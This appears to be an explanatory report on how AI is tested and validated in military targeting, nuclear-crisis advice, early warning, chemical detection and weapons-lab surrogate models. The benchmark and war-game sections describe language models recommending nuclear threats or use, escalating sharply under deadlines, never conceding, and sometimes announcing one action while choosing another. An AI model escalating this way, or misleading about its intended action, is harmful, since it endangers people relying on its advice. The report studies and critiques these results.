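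The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so these unnamed officials are the only source for its findings. They described a series of smaller failures. US records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although the school had its own walls and entrance by about 2017. One intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

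The site then went into Maven with the wrong classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. More time would have helped little if a reviewer only reread the same record. The reviewer needed the 2019 note or a recent satellite image.

Central Command's civilian-harm team, another possible check, did not review the site. Hegseth had cut the team from ten people to one. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials said this one did not happen partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team. It is unclear whether a review would have identified the school.

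Albergotti reported in March that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who had built the target lists, and said AI would have been unlikely to make such an error. Both this and the account above can be true, since people could have entered and kept the wrong classification, and other people could later have trusted software to catch it. The claim that AI would have done better is speculative. Software could have compared old and new images of the site, but the military experts Albergotti spoke to didn't know whether anyone had asked for that.

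Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was to blame. It may be right about its contract, but if staff believed Maven would check for stale intelligence and it didn't, this was a failure of validation. Testers could have revealed such a misunderstanding by planting a record of a barracks that had visibly become a school and watching whether anyone questioned it.

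The officials say Maven was part of the process that recommended the school and that people relied on it too much, but this has not been publicly established. Several outlets have repeated the claims, drawing on the same Bloomberg reporting and adding little independent confirmation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no published finding establishes that AI independently chose to attack the school. There is also no published finding that Claude had any part in selecting it.

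The UN mission concluded that the US had not taken every feasible step to check the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reported. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", Zee News reported. The mission's conclusion doesn't depend on whether AI was involved, since commanders had the same duty to check the target either way.

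Publishing the Pentagon report might settle some of these questions. Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

### The September hearing and the Pentagon's position

At a hearing on military AI held by the US House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five listed witnesses came from human rights organizations, research institutes and a university, and none came from the Defense Department or Palantir (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence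 in the Military Domain*). A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials with concerns that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

The Pentagon says that its use of AI follows the law and that, in Hegseth's words, "AI is not making lethal decisions." Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI helps staff process information while humans make the final decision about what to attack and when. Nothing published about the Iran campaign contradicts these statements. But the witnesses could accept them and still object, because a person can make the final decision on every target and catch hardly any errors. The law also doesn't settle how much checking is enough. It makes commanders responsible for their decisions, but Lyngaas reports that it sets no explicit limits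 on where in the targeting process they can use AI.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An automatic check for stale records is a sensible response to what the officials described, but it is hard to judge how well the feature works without knowing how many anomalies it missed.

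The new check could also make reviewers less careful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records are out of date, and reviewers working alone catch 60 per cent of them, so 20 get through. If software catches half of the 50, 10 get through as long as the reviewers stay as careful as before. If they relax and catch 10 per cent of what the software misses, 22 or 23 get through, more than without the software. Central Command could find out which happens by planting outdated records in an exercise and running it with the software on and then off.

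## What do tests of AI advice in nuclear crises show?

A planted-error exercise works because the testers know which recommendations are wrong, but they usually don't know which advice is wrong in a nuclear crisis. Suppose China has destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional missiles. One expert might advise threatening a nuclear response to stop the strikes, while another might expect the threat to make China strike faster. Past cases can't settle the disagreement because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war.

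Testers can't score a model's accuracy without an answer key, so they record which options it tends to choose, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, and how much its answers depend on how the question is worded. These measurements can show that a model is unreliable, but not that its advice is good.

### NDM Bench

In December 2026 Scale AI announced the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark (NDM Bench), which it built with the think tank CSIS. Scale sells AI products and services to defence and national-security customers, so it has a commercial interest in how governments buy and test AI. The researchers have published their scenarios, prompts and results, so outsiders can check their work.

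*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 short scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 are about how far a state should escalate a crisis. There are 25 each on whether a state should cooperate on arms control, how strongly it should act against another country's nuclear programme, and whether it should build nuclear weapons itself. The researchers put different countries in the decision-maker's role and varied some of the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

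For each escalation prompt, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. The paper's main measure, the "nuclear-option rate", combines the last two. It ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers were threats, as the table shows. (All figures are percentages. The first three columns are shares of answers and the last two are shares of prompts.)

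| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear in some runs, not in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 10 | 0 | 47 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 | 20 | 0.8 | 25 | 42 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55 | 8 | 0.7 | 49 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 58 | 11 | 1.9 | 72 | 13 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32 | 22 | 1.0 | 31 | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 | 15 | under 0.01 | 47 | 21 |
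| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | 9 | 0.7 | 36 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45 | 15 | 0.9 | 37 | 27 |

A program that picked options at random would choose a nuclear one 40 per cent of the time, and every model did so less often. "No escalation" was also the most common answer from all eight. But the rates depend heavily on which scenarios the specialists wrote. A set with more desperate situations would probably have produced more nuclear threats, so GLM's rate of 23 per cent does not predict how often it would recommend one in a real crisis.

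The models were often inconsistent. On average, all five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. This figure may exaggerate the inconsistency, because a model that gave its most common answer 84 or 85 per cent of the time would also give that answer in all five runs only about 43 per cent of the time (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43). The researchers also shuffled the options before each run and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. A less random setting would make a model's answers more consistent without improving its advice.

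On 24 per cent of escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of nuclear answers came from such prompts. An official who already wanted to make a nuclear threat could therefore repeat the prompt until the model recommended one.

### Which country is asking?

The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Pakistan had the second-highest rate, at 20 per cent. Every model except Claude chose nuclear options most often for North Korea.

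Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A model that gave every country the same advice would miss important differences in doctrine. The benchmark can't show how much of the difference in advice is reasonable, because nobody has established how much the advice should differ.

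Wording mattered less. The researchers added two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and the other raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together they raised the nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The language a model reasons in may matter more. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

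Restraint in a crisis also didn't carry over to other subjects. Claude had one of the lowest rates of choosing nuclear options, yet it refused arms-control cooperation in 54 per cent of its answers, more often than five of the other models. All eight models almost always advised against building nuclear weapons.

### What the answer format leaves out

NDM Bench doesn't let models ask for more information, suggest a private message to the other side or recommend waiting an hour, as a real adviser could. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 of those arms control responses proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the models' apparent hostility to arms control may therefore come from having only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" as options.

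The paper's worked example on stopping another state's nuclear programme also mislabels a military operation as "no intervention" and taking no action as "high intervention". This may be only a misprint in the appendix, but anyone relying on the results for that subject should check the labels in the published data. The error would not affect the escalation results.

The largest gap is that no human experts answered the same questions. The models' inconsistency would be less surprising if experts also contradicted themselves on a quarter of the prompts. Even ERNIE's 8 per cent rate of threatening nuclear force would look high if experts hardly ever did so. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers next.

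### Earlier war games

Researchers have also had models play out whole crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Some models got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

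The same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national-security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and how they differed on the rest depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state what a team would do. The simulated players hardly interacted, and giving them different backgrounds didn't reproduce the effect of background on real players.

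Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the rates they found are weak evidence about current systems. Their methods are still useful, especially the human comparison. Podcasts and news reports often claim that AI is more trigger-happy than people, and the blurb for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* presents this as something to explain. Of the four studies discussed here, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human players, and its game had no nuclear options.

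### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action, then chose an action that could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

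In 95 per cent of games at least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, and 76 per cent reached the threshold for threatening a strategic strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent figure counts any action at or above the level for tactical nuclear use, and the higher levels include threats of strategic strikes. Claude once described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". A game in which a model threatened a strategic strike without ever using a nuclear weapon would therefore count as one with tactical nuclear use, though the paper doesn't say whether this happened.

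All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which the game's accident rule raised to all-out war. This rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more violent, without telling the opponent that it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. This figure mostly measures how often Payne's software triggered accidents at random, but Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reported it as the share of games in which models went further than their own reasoning justified.

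The most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and it rarely crossed the tactical threshold in any open-ended game. In games with a deadline, it crossed that threshold every time and won six of eight. Payne warns that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, testers who used only open-ended games would have formed the wrong impression of GPT-5.2.

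### Why do the results look so different?

The same GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 escalation answers on NDM Bench. How can both results be right?

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. NDM Bench reports a share of answers, while Payne reports a share of games. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If a model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of decisions, and the decisions were independent, 47 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47), which is still far below 95 per cent.

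The rules probably explain much of the rest. In Payne's game, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side that got five points ahead won outright. The game treated nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could still win. Under these rules, escalating is often simply a good strategy. On NDM Bench, a model has nothing to win and can choose "no escalation" without losing anything.

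Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' tendency to escalate to their training texts. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that their enemies will believe them. The private discussions in which officials doubt those threats rarely become public. Models therefore learn much more about escalating than about how to accept defeat. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because models trained on much the same kind of text chose "no escalation" more often than any other option on NDM Bench.

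Panda and Reddie's other criticism is stronger. They argue that war games exist mainly to study how people decide under pressure, so a game without people produces data only about models. Payne partly agrees, since he wants researchers to calibrate the models against human reasoning before using them to study strategy. Someone deciding whether to let a model advise a headquarters needs data about models, but such data are much less useful to someone who wants to know what Russian or Chinese leaders would do.

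In September 2026 League and Dawson, in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, described their own game, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. They concluded that nobody knows where the escalation comes from. Some of this should be fairly easy to find out. Researchers could rerun Payne's games with the same models but give both sides a heavy penalty for any nuclear use. If nuclear use nearly vanished, the original scoring was the cause. They could then have human experts play under the original rules to see whether people escalate too.

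Despite these differences, the studies all show that models differ from one another and that their advice changes with circumstances a tester might not think to vary. In NDM Bench and Payne's games, models were also much more likely to threaten a nuclear strike than to start an all-out nuclear war.

### Should AI have a role in early warning or command?

According to FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, the United States already applies AI to some parts of its nuclear command, control and communications, a field that includes early warning. It is modernizing nearly all of its nuclear forces, at an estimated cost of at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but those humans could still depend on AI for information about an attack.

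Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could help people understand how a crisis might escalate, but that no responsible government could let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

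These arguments partly concern different uses of AI. Planners who use a model in peacetime to suggest ways a crisis could go wrong have months to discard bad suggestions, and one good suggestion may justify the effort. The dangers that Slovic and Lin describe arise during a crisis, when an official may have only minutes to judge the advice. Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, expects military planners to have stronger reasons to rely on AI when time is very short. If GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline is typical, tests run in calmer conditions are also least informative then.

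A fair case for AI in early warning would compare it with the people and software already doing the work, which also make mistakes. A program that flagged conflicts between satellite and radar data could prevent a disaster even if it was far from perfect. But it could also cause one if officers stopped checking the data themselves.

### What can the 1983 false alarm contribute?

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. By the usual account, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than a handful of missiles. The error was later attributed to sunlight reflected from clouds.

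Testers could give an early-warning system a high-confidence satellite report of a few missile launches, with nothing on radar, and see whether it pointed out that the two sources disagree. They could then vary the number of missiles, the radar data and the political situation. A useful system should become more or less confident as the evidence changes.

The Petrov incident is much less useful as a measure of accuracy. Every past warning of a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state was false, so a program that always answered "false alarm" would get a perfect score on the historical record and miss a real attack. Testers can only simulate real attacks, and a simulation reflects its designers' assumptions about what an enemy would do. A language model's training data also probably includes many accounts of the incident, so the model might repeat Petrov's conclusion that the alarm was false.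 Testers would have to disguise the case or write versions in which the attack is real.

Testers can check for false alarms by replaying years of ordinary sensor recordings that include satellite launches and missile tests, where they know what happened. But by the rule of three, ten years of recordings without a false alarm would show only that the rate is below about 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. To show that it is below one a century, they would need 300 years of recordings without a false alarm, all representative of future conditions.

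### What would validate the advice?

Testers can't mark a recommendation to threaten nuclear force as right or wrong, because experts may disagree about when to threaten an enemy. But testers can control the facts in an exercise, so they can include a false warning of an attack, and hardly anyone thinks a state should retaliate for an attack that never happened. For example, they could give 40 teams of staff officers the same crisis, with one false warning, and give half of the teams an AI adviser. They would then compare how many teams in each group discover the false warning, how long they take, and how many recommend an attack because of it.

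The exercise would have to use the whole system, with its real instructions, documents and connections, because these can change a model's answers. It would also need deadlines, missing information and an opponent who lies. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* similarly argues that benchmarks for military decisions need realistic conditions, in which an adversary is trying to hide its intentions.

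A good score on a benchmark such as NDM Bench would be weak evidence by comparison. Claude never chose nuclear use in 29,580 escalation responses. If these were independent trials, they would support the claim that it does so less than once in about 10,000 answers. But the responses came from only 76 scenarios. If each scenario is counted as one trial, then by the rule of three Claude might still choose nuclear use in up to about 4 per cent of similar scenarios. Real crises may also differ from the scenarios tested.

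Consistency doesn't show that a model is fit to advise in a crisis. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often. A model that answered "no escalation" to everything would be perfectly consistent, but its answers would contain no information about the crisis. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) acknowledges that following its recommended test practices would not by itself show that a model is ready to inform national-security decisions.

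## How is AI validated in CBRN defence and nuclear facilities?

Experts may never agree on the right advice in a nuclear crisis. CBRN defence usually does have right answers, because a sample of air either contains nerve agent or doesn't. But testers can hardly ever create the conditions they want to test. Real attacks are rare, and nobody may release nerve agent in a railway station to see whether a detector notices. (AI in nuclear early warning suffers from the same lack of real events.)

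Testers therefore rely on stand-ins for the real hazard. One is a simulant, a harmless substance that resembles an agent in some respect, such as how it spreads through air or which infrared wavelengths it absorbs. Testers also use archived signals, which are recordings from past measurements or tests, and fill many of the remaining gaps with simulation. The results apply to the real hazard only where the stand-in behaves like it.

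### What a simulant can get wrong

A chemical detector measures a property of the air, and its software identifies the substance that would explain the reading. Older software looks for a match in a library of known signatures. This works very well for known industrial chemicals in controlled conditions but is less certain for mixtures and new agents, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), a report by scientists who advise the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Machine learning may do better with both. If it misses an agent, people continue to breathe it, and a false alarm can cause a hospital to be evacuated unnecessarily.

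Suppose testers release a simulant, and the detector's signal averages 10 units, with random noise of standard deviation 2. They set the alarm to sound above 5.35 units to catch 99 per cent of releases (10 − 2.33 × 2 ≈ 5.35). If the real agent at the same concentration gives an average signal of only 7 units, the detector will catch about 80 per cent of releases. Another 3,000 trials with the simulant would make the 99 per cent estimate more precise but would not reveal the lower detection rate for the real agent.

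Errors are even harder to spot when developers use the same stand-in for training and testing. If a program that simulates infrared spectra puts one peak in the wrong place, the model learns to rely on the misplaced peak and gets a perfect score because every simulated test contains the same error.

Accuracy can fall sharply even in simulated tests. Boltin, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *An AI model for Rapid and Accurate Identification of Chemical Agents*, tested software that identifies a chemical from its victims' symptoms. A neural network got every case right on its training data. The researchers then generated 31,100 simulated patients by altering 5, 10 or 15 per cent of each chemical's listed symptoms, and the network's accuracy fell to between 67 and 21 per cent. WISER, an existing identification tool, got fewer than 2 per cent right. Nobody knows whether real patients' symptoms would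 differ from the lists by more than 15 per cent.

Tests on real measurements are better evidence. *Conditional Generative Framework with Peak-Aware Attention for Robust Chemical Detection under Interferences* (2026) describes a detector trained largely on synthetic data and tested on 676 real measurements of six chemicals in various combinations. It did badly with 12 training samples and came close to its best with more than 615. Synthetic data can therefore help a detector with real mixtures, at least of those six chemicals. The result is much weaker evidence of how the detector would handle a pollutant that was in neither the training data nor the test.

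Radiation is easier to work with, because testers can place a small sealed source in front of a detector. In *Threat determination for radiation detection from the Remote Sensing Laboratory*, a 2019 paper, models trained on simulated spectra performed well on measured data.

Chemical sensors have more trouble outside the laboratory. Moore, Paffenroth and colleagues (2023), in *ChemVise*, warn that even large, expensive sets of laboratory data may not prepare a model for real conditions. *Simulation-to-real transfer learning for infrared spectroscopic chemical sensing and analysis* (2026) reports that a model trained on simulated data outperformed older methods and could perform the same analysis on different instruments and in different laboratories without retraining. Its real-world tests on bacteria, medicinal herbs, microplastics and soil are encouraging for the method but provide little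 evidence about nerve agents.

Testers can partly correct for the difference between a simulant and the real agent by combining two kinds of test. A specialist laboratory compares the detector's response to tiny amounts of each in a sealed chamber. Other testers then release the simulant outdoors, among diesel fumes and in changing humidity, and adjust the results using the laboratory comparison. If the agent's signal was 70 per cent as strong as the simulant's in the chamber, they assume the same ratio outdoors. But damp air might weaken one signal more than the other, and nobody can check that fully without releasing the agent outdoors.

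### A thousand false alarms for each real one

A detector that catches 99 per cent of releases and gives a false alarm on only 1 per cent of clean samples can still produce far more false alarms than true ones when agent is rare. If one sample in 100,000 contains agent, 100,000 samples will produce about 1,000 false alarms (0.01 × 99,999) and, on average, 0.99 true ones, or about 1,010 false alarms for each true one. At one sample a minute, the detector would give about 14 false alarms a day, and staff would soon stop evacuating the station.

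This example assumes a release every 69 days, far too often for any real station. With one contaminated sample every ten years, the detector would give about 53,000 false alarms for each true one. Testers can easily miss this problem in an ordinary trial. If they use 500 contaminated samples and 500 clean ones, the same detector gives 495 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms are real.

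Testers can measure false alarms without any agent by leaving the detector in a working station for months and treating practically every alarm as false. By the rule of three, 300,000 samples without an alarm would support a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. That would take about seven months at one sample a minute, and longer in practice, because consecutive samples of the same air aren't independent. Testers would also need to repeat the test at other stations and in other seasons. These tests wouldn't measure how many real releases the detector catches.

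### What does a second detector change?

Now the station adds a second detector with the same error rates, and staff evacuate only when both sound. If the detectors' errors are independent, only 1 clean sample in 10,000 sets off both, so there are about 10 false alarms for each true one instead of 1,010. The catch rate falls from 99 to 98 per cent because a miss by either detector prevents an evacuation.

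Bayes' rule gives the same answer and extends easily to further alarms. Each alarm is 99 times as likely during a release as in clean air (0.99 / 0.01), so it multiplies the odds of a real release by 99. The odds start at 1 to 99,999, rise to 1 to 1,010 after the first alarm and reach about 1 to 10 after the second. A third independent alarm would make a release nearly ten times as likely as a false alarm. OPCW's advisers cite a European project, EU-SENSE, that used networks of such calculations to combine readings from fixed and mobile sensors.

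All of this depends on the two detectors giving false alarms independently. A second copy of the same detector would add very little, because the cleaning fluid that sets off the first would also set off the second. The OPCW report therefore favours "orthogonal" sensors, which measure different physical or chemical properties, so that a substance that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. The report treats the failures of such sensors as uncorrelated, which goes too far because heat or damp could still affect both. If a fifth of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, the station would have about 200 false alarms for each true one. Testers can measure this overlap by running both detectors in ordinary air and counting how often they sound together.

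AI can also combine readings from two sensors, for example by learning to rely less on one of them when the air is dry. But both sensors' readings then pass through the same model, so a fault in it can undo the benefit of having two sensors. Testers have to evaluate the combined system as well as its parts.

### What the OPCW plans to do

The OPCW working group met during 2025 and made 16 recommendations. One asks the organisation's staff to evaluate AI models for detecting and identifying chemicals, and to develop new ones where necessary. Staff should also find out whether combining sensors helps, and validate models that interpret readings from sensors on drones and other uncrewed platforms. The group wants the OPCW's Designated Laboratories to help check models against reference standards. It also expects useful information from the OPCW AI Research Challenge, which covers predicted spectra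 and chemical forensics. These plans are sensible, but they don't yet provide validation results.

Advisers also hope that AI can predict the properties of little-studied nerve agents, which would help staff choose detectors and protective equipment before an attack. They cite models that predicted the results of nine toxicity tests with an average balanced accuracy of 87 per cent across 190,000 chemicals. Repeated animal tests agreed only 81 per cent of the time. The models' accuracy is impressive for screening chemicals, but an average across so many is little evidence of accuracy for a group as small and unusual as these nerve agents, and an inspector who chose a mask because of a wrong prediction could die.

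The report warns that an attacker who understands a detection model could get it to classify a hazardous substance as harmless. Running the model for months in a station with clean air wouldn't reveal this weakness, so validation also needs a red team that works under strict security.

### Where will the cloud go?

After a release of hazardous material, officials need to know which streets to evacuate. Conventional programs calculate how wind carries the substance, and AI can approximate their results much faster. According to the OPCW report, advanced models can already simulate chemical dispersion in real time, which is useful for training inspectors. However, a fast model can still predict the cloud's location incorrectly.

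Even a 10-degree error in the predicted direction would put the centre of the predicted cloud about 880 metres off at a distance of 5 kilometres (5,000 × tan 10°). Officials could then send people out of safe buildings and into the agent.

Testers could release a harmless tracer gas, measure it with a grid of samplers and compare the readings with the model's predicted map. But an agent released as droplets may settle on the ground, while a tracer gas stays in the air, so a model that passed the trial could still miss a contaminated playground near the release. Testers would also do better to count the people left in danger and the people moved needlessly separately than to use average error, because leaving 100 people in danger is much worse than moving 100 people needlessly.

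Running the model twice also helps, once with the weather forecast that officials would have had and once with the wind measured during the trial. If only the first run is wrong, the error comes from the forecast, and retraining the model on more simulated clouds won't fix it. The comparison matters for AI because a model can match a conventional program almost perfectly and reproduce all of that program's errors.

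### Warheads that nobody may detonate

Weapons laboratories have the same problem with surrogates, the fast models that imitate their physics simulations. The United States stopped nuclear explosive tests in 1992. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, pointed out that this rules out direct experimental verification of the stockpile. The directors of the three weapons laboratories must still report every year whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether they need to resume nuclear testing. For this assessment, they use old test data, experiments without a nuclear explosion, simulation and expert judgement.

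Since 2001 the laboratories have organized part of this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Engineers identify the steps a warhead must complete and set a threshold for each. The margin, M, is the distance between the expected performance and the threshold. The uncertainty, U, is how far off those two figures could be.

In an example from the National Academies, a component needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and receives 150, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the uncertainty is 15, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) is 3.3. A ratio above 1 means the component should work even if the voltage it needs is at the top of its range and the voltage it receives is at the bottom. If the two uncertainties are independent and random, engineers might instead combine them as √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11, which raises the ratio to about 4.5. Because the same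 component can have either ratio, a ratio means little unless engineers explain how they calculated it.

In 2009 the National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* called the method sound and valuable, but found that it relied on expert judgement and that the laboratories hadn't identified all the important steps and margins. A senior manager at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, told the reviewers that measuring uncertainty was still only a goal. That may well have changed since. The review concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without nuclear tests if its design was sufficiently "close" to tested ones, and asked them to find ways to measure closeness.

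The same arithmetic applies to learned models, because a surrogate's error adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a surrogate predicts the voltage in the example to within 5 volts of the full simulation. U rises to 20 and M/U falls to 2.5, which is still comfortable. But engineers measured that 5-volt error on cases that resembled the training data. If the surrogate is wrong by 40 volts for a component older than any in the training data, U is really 55 and the ratio is 0.9, so the component might fail even though the official calculation still gives 2.5.

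A physics simulation can also fail outside the conditions in which engineers validated it, but it starts from equations, such as those for the conservation of energy, while a learned model infers relationships from data. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast and makes 16 recommendations for learned models of physical systems. For example, it recommends that developers state the conditions in which they validated a model and those in which people will use it, and that they quantify the uncertainty of its predictions. Developers can also build physical laws into the model, which rules out some impossible answers, but a prediction can obey the conservation of energy and still be wrong.

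Another difficulty is the shortage of experimental data. The weapons laboratories' plan for AI, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), estimates that a model typically needs tens of thousands to millions of training samples. There have been relatively few full-scale experiments, so the laboratories have to add simulated data. A surrogate model may then approximate a simulation that itself approximates a real nuclear test, and comparing the surrogate with the simulation checks only the first approximation.

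The strategy reports that surrogates can be up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation with a limited loss of accuracy, which would let designers explore many more options. But a search through 10,000 designs will tend to favour those whose margins the surrogate overestimates, much as picking the best of 20 trained models inflates the chosen model's score. The search may also lead designers away from tested warheads, where the argument that a new design is similar to a tested one is weakest. Running the chosen designs through the full simulation would catch errors in the surrogate but not errors in the simulation. Ahrens and colleagues want the laboratories to limit AI to validated solutions, or keep a human in the loop, for high-consequence decisions until they have resolved such problems.

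The laboratories already use AI widely. A nominee for a post at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US stockpile programme, said in written answers reported by The Washington Times (2025) that the agency was using AI to maintain and modernize every current type of warhead. NNSA's *ASC Newsletter* reports that engineers modelling a design for the W93 warhead ran simulations 35 times faster. They had changed the AI tools, the numerical methods and the processors, so the figure doesn't show how much AI contributed. It also doesn't show whether the simulations were accurate. The Department of Energy's web page on the agency's AI work gives no validation results.

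Some of the work is easier to check. In June 2026 NNSA unveiled Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it developed with AI, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle* (2026). Engineers can fly the vehicle and compare the flight with their predictions. A successful flight is evidence about aerodynamics and structure, but it can't validate a model of a nuclear explosion.

### What do nuclear regulators ask for?

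Nuclear plants could use AI to plan maintenance, inspect welds, watch for fires or advise control-room staff. A mistake might cause an unnecessary repair or leave a safety system out of order. The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators set out a shared view in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They list principles for companies to consider and state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

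It sorts AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. If AI helps engineers design a safety system, a failure could be serious, but they have time to check its output, and the regulators expect a robust process for doing so. If AI helps control or protect a reactor, people may not have time to check its output, so the AI must work properly or a more robust system must contain its failures. Companies may have more freedom where a failure would have little effect on safety or security.

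Even an AI system that seems to have little effect can cause trouble. The regulators describe AI that reduces maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts more demands on its safety systems. If the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands and AI raises the number of shutdowns from one a year to four, the expected time between protection failures drops from 10,000 years to 2,500, even though the protection system itself has not changed. A test of the AI's maintenance forecasts could easily miss this effect.

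According to the regulators, no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail within a system, and testing alone can't give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe. This is too pessimistic for some narrow tasks, such as finding defects in images of welds, where enough independent, representative trials can put a limit on the failure rate. But that limit would not cover a different metal or camera, and the regulators' caution makes more sense for reactor safety, which may depend on much rarer failures.

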